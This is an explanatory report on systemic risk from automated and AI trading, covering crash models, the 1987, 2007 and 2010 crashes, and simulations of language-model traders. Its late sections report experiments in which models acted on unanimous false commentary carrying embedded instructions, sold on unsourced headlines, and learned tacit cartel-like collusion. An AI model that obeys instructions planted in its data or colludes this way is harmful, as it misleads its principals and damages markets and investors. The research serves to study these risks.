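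The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of hires is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with the human evaluators. In an example with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4%. The result also doesn't always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and in another with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, everyone gains from using it.

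Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would achieve. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) The result holds for any number of firms and many sources of advice. They regard it as reassuring, although losing up to half the possible value would be serious for most industries.

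The proof needs two assumptions that an unprecedented event could break. The first is that no candidate has a negative value. Bad loans and bad trades lose money, and Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which a shared algorithm turned an overall gain into an overall loss. The second is that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without this assumption, there is no limit on the damage. A lender's program trained before 2020 might have ranked busy restaurants above parcel couriers, and during a lockdown it would have been wrong about most such pairs. If every lender had used that program, there would have been no independent ranking to correct it.

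### The race to leave first

So far, each firm has followed its own rule without trying to guess what the others will do. Guessing can make things worse. In *Liquidity Black Holes*, Morris and Shin (2004) consider traders who each must sell if their losses reach a limit that only they know. When the price is close to those limits, one trader's sale gives the others a reason to sell before the price falls further, much as bank customers rush to withdraw their money because they expect other customers to empty the bank.

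In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a model of this kind to study what changes when some investors are AI systems. Each of a very large number of investors must either run (sell up and leave) or stay. The strength of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors it can lose before it collapses. Running pays 0. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* only if there is no crisis. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, an investor who stays gains 1 if the system survives and loses 1 if it doesn't.

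Nobody observes θ exactly. Each investor gets a private reading of it with some error, and runs if the reading is below a cut-off. An investor whose reading is exactly at the cut-off has no idea how many others have lower ones, so any share of runners from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that the share is below θ is then θ itself, which makes staying worth *b*θ − *c* on average. This is zero when

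θ = *c*/*b*

With these payoffs, the system collapses whenever its strength is below 0.5. A system with a strength of 0.45 could survive losing 44% of its investors, but it collapses because they expect each other to leave.

AI systems may get more accurate readings than people do. This doesn't move the threshold, but it changes how many investors run on each side of it. If all errors within the stated range are equally likely, the shares are as follows:

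| Strength of the system | Share who run if readings are off by up to 0.2 | Share who run if readings are off by up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 37.5% | 0% |

Better information therefore prevents needless selling when the system is sound, but makes the collapse complete when it is not. It also makes the shift between these outcomes more abrupt, so there is less warning.

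Speed does move the threshold. Suppose AI systems always get out when they try, while people succeed only with probability *p*, because their orders are slower. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

θ = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

With *c*/*b* still 0.5 and *p* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 if every investor is human, 0.4 if half are AI and 0.5 if all are. A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive the human investors but not the mixed group. Slow orders protect the system by keeping some money in it. Replacing slow investors with fast ones removes that protection, even if the new investors are no more nervous.

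Public information can also be destabilising. If all investors rely heavily on the same public figures, the same facts can lead everyone to stay because they expect the others to stay, or everyone to run because they expect the others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely, because firms train similar systems on data from the same few vendors. A false report could then be enough to start a run on a sound financial system.

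The model shows why speed and shared information might matter, but not how much, since Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate μ or *p* for any real market. Investors in the model can also only stay or leave. They can't buy what others are selling, which a fast program with spare cash might do.

### Leaving because the data look wrong

A firm may also stop trading because it no longer trusts its inputs. Pausing is sensible for that firm and costs it little. But many of these firms make their money by standing ready to buy and sell, so when one pauses, everyone else loses a trading partner.

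Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares at every cent below the current price. Together they buy 10,000 shares for each cent the price falls, so a sale of 50,000 shares lowers it by 5 cents. If eight of the ten have paused, the remaining two buy only 2,000 shares per cent, and the same sale lowers the price by 25 cents. A sudden fall that large looks strange too, so it might make the last two firms pause as well.

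The outcome depends heavily on whether the firms' alarms go off together. If all ten firms pause after a fall of 4 cents, they buy 40,000 shares and nobody is left to buy the other 10,000. If five still pause at 4 cents but the other five wait for a fall of 10 cents, those five buy the remaining shares over the next 2 cents, and the price falls by 6 cents in all. A market with varied alarms can therefore absorb a sale that would overwhelm it if every firm used the same detector, even an excellent one.

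In slides on *The Impact of Computer Based Trading on Systemic Risk*, Zigrand lists unreliable data and feedback loops as ways computer trading can create systemic risk. He says that the two can combine, and that speed and lack of diversity make both worse. A person who sees an odd price can phone a colleague at another firm to check it, but a program that has to act within a thousandth of a second can't. Other programs that detect its withdrawal from the market can't check the price either.

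### When automation steadies a market

The same arithmetic shows how buyers could keep a market stable. Suppose forced sellers add 0.8% to every 1% fall, which on its own would turn a 4% shock into a 20% fall. If other traders respond to each 1% fall by buying enough to push the price up by 0.5%, the net effect is a further fall of only 0.3%, and the total fall is 5.7%. Programs can play this part well because they can buy within moments of a fall and won't sell in response to it unless their rules require it.

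The buyers need capital that their risk limits leave them free to use. In the model that Danielsson and colleagues published in 2013, institutions with plenty of capital calm the market by buying as prices fall. When the same institutions have too little capital, they sell as prices fall and disrupt the market. A rule that works well after three good years may therefore do damage after three bad weeks, even if nobody has changed it.

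Diversity helps because a seller needs a buyer who disagrees, but agreement isn't always harmful. If all the traders correctly see that a share worth $120 is selling for $100, their buying closes the gap sooner than it would if their opinions were mixed. Ross and colleagues separate the part of each trader's action that moves the price towards the asset's true value from the part that doesn't. The correlated-error formula applies only to the second part.

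In theory, automated markets can be unstable without being more volatile from day to day. Degryse notes that a British report on computer-based trading found no evidence that high-frequency trading raises volatility, but adds that volatility may be a poor guide to instability. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and extreme ones worse. If they are right, a long period of calm would be weak evidence of safety, and through the risk limits it would also encourage firms to borrow more.

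An unprecedented event is hardest on the traders who buy when prices are too low, because they need some idea of what an asset is worth. In April 2020, oil at $5 a barrel was cheap by every past record. Customers of Interactive Brokers who bought it at that price and held it until settlement lost far more than they had paid.

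## Market crashes in which automated trading took part

Three US market crashes are documented well enough to compare with those theories. In October 1987, pension funds following computer models sold shares as prices fell. In August 2007, hedge funds that picked shares by formula lost heavily for three days before prices reversed on the fourth. On 6 May 2010, while a program sold futures without regard to price, share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. How much of each fall automated trading caused is still disputed.

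### October 1987: selling because prices had fallen

Portfolio insurance was a way for a pension fund to limit its losses without buying an insurance policy. A computer model calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund moved from shares into cash as prices fell, and back into shares as they rose. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash and reported that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Most of the firms that ran these models traded index futures, whose value follows a list of shares, because futures were faster and cheaper to sell than the shares.

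The portfolio insurance rule protects a single fund well enough if somebody else is willing to buy, but it does not account for how many other funds are following it. By October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. Managers who felt insured had also put more of their funds into shares, so there was more to sell.

The fall began for ordinary reasons. On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday night the market had fallen about 10%. Even on the lower estimate of $60 billion, the models then required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

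| Day | Change in the Dow Jones index | Futures sold by portfolio insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | $530 million |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points | $965 million |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points | at least $2.8 billion |

The figure for Monday, 19 October 1987, covers only three portfolio insurers. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. The Dow fell 22.6% that day, far more than on either of its two worst days in 1929.

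Slow orders protect the system in Danielsson and Uthemann's model of investors racing to leave, but the portfolio insurers' slowness in 1987 may have made the crash worse. Traders at other institutions understood the insurers' rule and could see that the insurers were behind on the sales it required, so these traders sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

Index arbitrage carried the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the share market in New York. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the matching shares whenever the futures are unusually cheap, which normally keeps the two prices together. On Monday morning, many of the dealers responsible for individual shares in New York had so many sell orders that they delayed the start of trading, and the published index still used Friday's prices for those shares. Because futures had already dropped, they appeared to be at a record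 discount to the index. The arbitrageurs ordered sales of shares at whatever price they could get, and got much less than they expected when trading opened. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves, and prices rose for an hour.

The *Final Report* (1988) of an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange also treated the opening discount as more apparent than real. It found similar distortions at several other points over the two critical days.

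The task force concluded that outside events started the fall and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" made it much worse. Portfolio insurers accounted for 17% of futures sales on Friday, excluding market makers, and for 28% of the public's futures trading in the first half hour on Monday. These are large shares for a handful of firms, but most of the selling came from others. London's share index had also fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which suggests that investors had reasons to sell unrelated to American portfolio insurance. London is an imperfect comparison, though, because some US fund managers were selling American shares there to get ahead of the selling they expected at home.

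The total value of US shares dropped by about $1 trillion during the fall, though only 3% of them changed hands. The task force took this as a sign that the way the markets worked was partly to blame. But one would also expect this if most investors had decided that shares were worth less, because prices can fall a long way with little trading when nearly everyone agrees.

Accounts from other bodies include the CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988). In *October 19*, a reading list he compiled as a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Grundfest (1988) discussed a comparison of these studies to *Rashomon*, the film in which every witness tells a different story. He suggested that Zatoichi, the blind samurai, might be a better comparison. The order of events and the size of the insurers' sales make it hard to believe that the sales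 had no effect, but nobody has established how far the market would have fallen without them.

### August 2007: many funds with the same positions

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 used formulas to choose some shares to buy and others to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. By holding equal amounts of each, a fund could profit if the shares it bought did better than the shares it sold short, and be largely unaffected if the whole market rose or fell. In the week of 6 August, some of the most successful of these funds had record losses, although the market as a whole barely reacted at first.

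The funds kept their trades secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The weight on share *i* was

−(1/N) × (yesterday's return on *i* − yesterday's average return)

where N is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1%, a share that rose 3% got a weight of −2%/N, and one that fell 1% got +2%/N. The strategy makes money when some of yesterday's differences reverse.

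Before trading costs, this earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006, partly because more funds were competing for the same profits. To match its 1998 return, a fund in 2006 would have needed positions worth about eight times its own money. Khandani and Lo calculated the results with and without this extra borrowing:

| Day in August 2007 | Simulated strategy | With positions of eight times capital | S&P 500 share index |
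|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With the borrowing, the strategy lost over a quarter of its capital in three days and then made most of it back in one. The daily returns add up to a loss of only 1.72% for the week, but a fund had to keep its positions until Friday to get that result. Many funds had cut theirs on Wednesday or Thursday, by choice or because they had reached limits set by their lenders, so they took the losses and missed much of the recovery.

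The likely explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, starting the kind of loop that shared risk limits can cause. Each fund's risk limit accounted for its own losses but not for how many other funds held the same shares. The funds had learned from the same price history and often used risk models from the same few vendors, so their holdings could be expected to overlap a good deal.

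Newspapers reported that well-known funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, a move of that size would not be expected even once in the history of the universe. The bell curve was probably the wrong model for days when many funds had to close their positions at once.

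Friday's rebound is the best evidence for a forced sale. If bad news had made the shares less valuable, their prices would probably have stayed down. The same simulated strategy also showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at other hedge funds, so this kind of trading had probably changed in between. The obvious possibilities are that more money was invested in it and that funds were borrowing more.

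In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of about 805 million trades to study trading within each day. Their simulations suggest that there was forced selling on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and on 6 August from the opening until 1 p.m. Firms that normally buy and sell at short notice appear to have put less money at risk from 8 August. A simulated trader who bought shares that had just fallen earned more by holding them for longer, which fits a shortage of traders willing to wait.

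These times are estimates based on the returns of hypothetical portfolios. The trading records don't identify who traded, so they can't show which fund sold first or why. Khandani and Lo call their explanation speculative and tentative in both papers.

### 6 May 2010: a program that followed volume

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share indices were already down more than 4% on worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 worth $50 times the index. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, citing the *New York Times*, names the company as Waddell & Reed.

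The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report by SEC and CFTC staff, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). Tying sales to volume is usually a way to avoid disturbing a market, since heavy trading tends to mean that there are plenty of buyers. In the previous three days, traders had exchanged an average of about 99 E-minis a second. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute.

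Much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and avoid holding much for long. When they bought contracts from the fund's program, they soon sold them again, often to each other. Each resale counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though no new long-term buyers had appeared.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell 75,000 E-minis |
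| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7%, to a low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers' orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the exchange halts trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading restarts and the price soon begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

*Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reproduces the official report's summary, which describes fast traders passing contracts among themselves as a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the trading halt, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Trading volume was therefore very high, even though anyone with a large number of contracts to sell would have found hardly any buyers.

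The same company had sold as many contracts before without a crash. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This makes the choice of program look important, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the market was calmer on the earlier occasion.

### Did the fast traders behave differently?

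Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that traded actively but never built up large holdings, and called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders". They chose these accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so the crash couldn't affect which ones were included.

These traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They and the slower market makers combined always held fewer than 6,000, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The researchers compared second-by-second changes in holdings with changes in price. During the fall, the relationship was about the same as on the earlier days for the fast traders, but it changed for the market makers.

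The finding that the fast traders behaved as usual does not clear them of blame, because they usually sold quickly when their holdings grew. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, accepting whatever price buyers offered, as the price fell sharply. They were also unusually active just before prices moved. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of all aggressive sales, but 55% of the last hundred contracts sold before the best available price dropped. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

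Most of the fund's contracts went mainly to a different group of traders, who probably bought E-minis and sold the matching shares in New York. As in 1987, this kept prices in the two markets aligned and spread the fall from futures to shares.

### When the other programs stopped

The crash in individual shares came slightly later and had a different cause. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically if prices moved too far. The price limit served as a kind of detector for abnormal conditions, and the fallback was to stop. According to the official summary that Can Turtles Fly reproduces, staff then had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, whether exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe that they hadn't heard about yet and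 that their programs weren't built for.

So many firms withdrew or cut back that some shares had almost no buyers just as other automatic orders arrived. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. These orders are meant to limit losses, but they can't if nobody is offering a reasonable price.

Some sales then went through at "stub quotes", the prices a market maker posts when it must quote at all times but does not want to trade. It could, for example, offer to buy at a cent. Nobody expected these offers to be accepted, but that afternoon some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and that the market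 briefly lost about $1 trillion in value.

A five-second trading halt seems to have helped the E-mini market. The exchange's system imposed it because the next trades would have taken the price outside a preset range of six index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price soon began to recover, even though the fund's program sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, over the next few minutes.

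A trading halt stops everyone at once, so sellers have to wait while buyers return. When individual firms pause, sellers keep trading without them. This may be why the halt seems to have calmed prices while the firms' pauses seem to have made the fall worse, though one halt isn't enough evidence to tell whether prices would have recovered anyway.

The program sold more contracts after the halt than before it, 40,000 in all, and sold them faster, yet the price was rising. This also complicates the case against the program. A large automatic sale was therefore not enough to push prices down, and the effect also depended on how many other traders were willing to buy.

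### Rival explanations and the Sarao case

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the lack of buyers before the fund's program caused damage. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several other accounts, including two that disagree about the program's orders in a way that detailed records can settle. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would make it less likely to have driven the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

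Menkveld and Yueshen also suspect that the usual link between the E-mini and a large fund tracking the same index broke down, so traders stopped moving selling pressure from one to the other. David Easley and two colleagues found abnormal order patterns in the hours before the crash that can make market makers afraid of trading with better-informed people. Neither rules out the official account, because a large sale would do the most damage in a nervous market with fewer buyers.

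In 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities charged a different suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. Such orders can mislead other traders and their programs about how many people want to sell. Sarao used software that kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

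The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers on 6 May. At times his orders made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. But he switched the software off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but it doesn't establish that he caused the crash. He may have helped to weaken the market earlier in the afternoon.

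Researchers can't test this with the trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used, because those records contain only completed trades, and a successful spoofing order is cancelled before it trades. They would need the exchange's record of every order placed, changed and cancelled. Even then, they would have to estimate what other traders would have done if those traders had never seen Sarao's orders.

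### Sharp moves since 2025

As of early December 2026, no official investigation appears to have attributed a sharp market move of 2025 or 2026 to automated or AI trading. The steep falls of April 2025 followed the announcement of new US tariffs, but automated trading could still have contributed. Automatic selling seems to have worsened the fall of October 1987, which also had an obvious trigger.

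The lack of an official finding is weak evidence that programs played no part. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates the main report to 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, and the charges against Sarao took far longer. A finding about AI would be even harder to reach, because trading records can show which account placed an order and how fast, but they don't normally show whether a language model, a fixed formula or a person chose it.

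### What trading records can and cannot show about cause

Trading records can rule out some explanations, but nobody can rerun 6 May without the fund's program, and subtracting its sales from the total is a poor substitute. Long-term sellers sold over 80,000 E-minis net during the fall, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. Subtracting the program's sales of about 35,000 would seem to remove the whole imbalance, but so would subtracting the roughly 45,000 sold by the other long-term sellers. Both calculations wrongly assume that everyone else would have traded exactly as before, even though most of them were reacting to the price.

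Within the same second, fast traders' sales may lower the price and a falling price may lead them to sell, so Kirilenko and colleagues say they make no causal claims from their comparison of holdings and prices.

When traders withdraw from a market, their absence may turn a fall into a crash, but it leaves no trades to study. After the 2010 flash crash, investigators learned why firms had paused trading by interviewing them. Khandani and Lo had to infer a similar withdrawal in 2007 from the profits of simulated trading strategies.

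In their first paper, "What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?", Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew the answer to that question. A year later they had changed their minds and thought that those directly involved might not have understood what was happening in the market around them, though each fund knew what it had sold.

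## Simulations and laboratory experiments with AI traders

Several teams have tested AI traders in simulated markets and laboratory experiments since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. In a Federal Reserve experiment, language models followed the crowd less than people did. In another simulation, a few hundred AI traders crashed a share's price because they all sold in response to the same false headline. The results seem to conflict partly because "AI trader" can mean a language model, a program that learns by trial and error, or a set of fixed rules that stands in for either.

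### Do language models follow the crowd?

In a 2009 experiment, the economists Cipriani and Guarino asked 32 finance professionals in London to trade an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), replacing the professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or pass. Each gets a private hint, which is white 70% of the time if the asset is worth 100 and blue 70% of the time if it is worth 0. Everyone can also see the price and the earlier trades.

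In one version, the price adjusts fully to every trade. It starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and to about 84 after two. A trader who then gets a blue hint should weigh it against the two white hints that the purchases imply. This makes the asset worth 70, which is less than the price, so the trader should sell. In this version, traders always do best by following their own hints.

In the other version, the price moves slowly because the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the asset's value, while the traders know that something has. After two purchases the price is only about 58, but a trader with a blue hint should value the asset at about 69. It is therefore sensible for the trader to follow the herd and buy, which is more profitable than following the hint and selling.

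| Share of decisions that followed the private hint | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |

When the price adjusted fully, the models ignored their hints and bought or sold regardless in about 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. In these cases, the models always traded against the crowd. When the price adjusted slowly, they never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in over a third of decisions.

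The models' written explanations suggest that some of this independence was a mistake. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model worked out the asset's value from its own hint alone. One model bought at 15.52 after a blue hint, reasoning that the hint meant the asset was worth 30. It ignored the run of sales that had pushed the price so low.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding was the best choice. With this guidance, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Telling a model only to act as a professional trader who maximises profits changed very little, but a firm that trains a model on trading profits might teach it to herd.

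The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Hansen and Lee also stress that they were not trying to model a realistic market. Each trader in a round traded at most once, so none of them had debts, risk limits or a position to exit.

### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues tested whether different language models make similar trades for reasons other than the asset's value. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trades that the gap explained, then compared the remainders across models.

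The leftovers were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Pairs made by the same company did not differ significantly from other pairs. The variance of one model's leftover was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not bring it below about 0.010. That remaining 0.010 is the part of the correlated-error formula that adding traders can't remove.

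A leftover isn't always an error, since a sensible trader might also react to trends and analysts. The 21 pairs are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could strongly influence the result.

Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with one asset, alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. The AI traders received a slightly inaccurate signal of this value. The price stayed closer to the true value when there were more AI traders. When all the traders were AI, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

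In another test, every AI trader also received eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25–30%. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. A trader that accepts the commentary will think the asset is worth between about 92 and 96, and will sell when it should buy. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

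| Model | Share of trades that moved the price towards the true value |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% |

The figure was 100% for all three with neutral commentary. Sonnet did worst here, though it was the most capable of the three on the general tests.

This was a harsh test because the commentary was unanimous and constant, and it included instructions to use the lower estimate. The test therefore partly measured whether models obey instructions in their data. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the experiment shows what happens when identical traders read the same false text, but not whether the correlations between different models would be strong enough to cause trouble.

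### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, estimated how many AI traders it would take for one false report to crash a share price. They first gave three language models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline saying the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

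Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market whose agents sold as often as the real models had. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading system needs to think. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100, but each share sold moved the price further when the market was volatile. The headline reached about 93% of the agents. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. The results for the DeepSeek agents were:

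| Agents | Shares they held | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |

The other two models' results were within eight percentage points of these, and all three models crashed the market in every run with 300 agents.

The speed of the selling mattered as well as the amount. A program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6% when no agents were present. The 300 agents held fewer than 120,000 shares, but nearly all of them sold within four minutes, before buyers could absorb the sales.

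The agents could also worsen a crash they hadn't started. A larger sale, modelled on the one in May 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 agents that tended to sell when prices fell. But agents using the model Luna never traded without a headline, so they could start a crash but would not have amplified this one.

The threshold of 150 to 200 agents applies only to shares traded about as thinly as the simulated one. For a large company's shares, the threshold would be far higher. Still, Wang and Saxena note that the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, so a few hundred of them could plausibly hold shares in the same small company.

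### Shared rules or shared models

Those markets had only one asset, so any shared opinion about it affected the whole market. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market of 20 shares, using the daily returns of large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The AI advisers, which were simple programs, managed 5% of the market for many clients. Kohli based the correlation between their opinions partly on the results of Ross and colleagues.

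Each adviser formed opinions about individual shares and traded on them. Half the clients also had a rule that limited volatility by keeping only this fraction of their usual shareholding:

min(1, target volatility / current volatility)

If the target volatility is 12% a year and current volatility doubles to 24%, the rule requires selling half the client's shares. Under another rule, which applied to 30% of clients, the adviser halved the shareholding once the client's portfolio was more than 15% below its peak.

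Kohli found that, in the worst 1% of cases, the advisers' own trading pushed the market down over five days by more than 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the increase.

Kohli then changed one thing at a time, keeping the clients and the random events the same:

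| Change | Effect on the rare large falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% |
| More personal opinions for each client | +6% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Capping the advisers' total trading on days when it gets large | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the selling rules between clients | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

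The result for ten providers is indistinguishable from zero. An adviser that rates one share poorly usually sells it to buy another, so the overall market barely moves even when all the advisers make the same trades. The selling rules, by contrast, reduce holdings of every share at once. The combined changes had no measurable cost for clients. The cap took effect on only 0.7% of days because the other two changes had already prevented most of the selling that would have triggered it.

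The best remedy depended on the rule. When every client had the volatility rule, varying its settings reduced the falls by 65%. Spreading out trades reduced them by only 19%, because a volatile market triggers this rule for everyone, however slowly they sell. When every client had the 15% rule, spreading out trades reduced the falls by 34%. Varying the settings had no clear effect, because clients with different portfolios already reached the 15% limit at different times.

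Having more providers limited the market's fall when only one of them went wrong. Kohli made one provider's advisers falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, regardless of the number of providers.

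Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 fall of about 40% by almost 9 percentage points. They made the 2008 fall slightly shallower, because they sold early and started buying back before prices reached their lowest point. The three remedies cut the extra fall in 2020 to about 2.5 points, but this figure is uncertain by about the same amount because there were only three runs.

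All these figures come from a model whose parameters Kohli chose, since no market yet has AI advisers on this scale. Nobody knows what share of clients would use each rule, or how similar the settings would be. Kohli tried 14 other sets of assumptions, and the combined remedies reduced the rare falls by 59–70% in every one. But none of these versions explicitly includes investors who try to profit by buying what the advisers sell, or by selling before them. Such investors could make the falls much smaller or larger.

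### Speculators that learn to inflate prices

The AI traders in those experiments do damage by selling for a bad reason or at a bad time. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes programs that do damage because they are good at making money. He studied them with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, using a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Leaving aside the effect on later profits, the program updates an entry after each trade by

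new value = (1 − *w*) × old value + *w* × latest profit

If the weight *w* is 0.1 and an action valued at 10 earns 4, its value falls to 9.4. The program usually picks the action with the highest value, but it sometimes tries others.

In the first experiments, several of these programs had private information about an asset. Each could have made a quick profit by trading heavily on it, but this would have moved the price and reduced profits for them all. They often learned to trade less, as members of a cartel would, even though they could not communicate.

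Whether and how the programs held back from aggressive trading depended on how much random trading there was. With little random trading, they learned that a large price move would lead the others to trade aggressively, so they avoided causing one. With a lot, they permanently stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". With a moderate amount, they competed. When they held back, prices reflected less of their information, and the asset was harder to trade.

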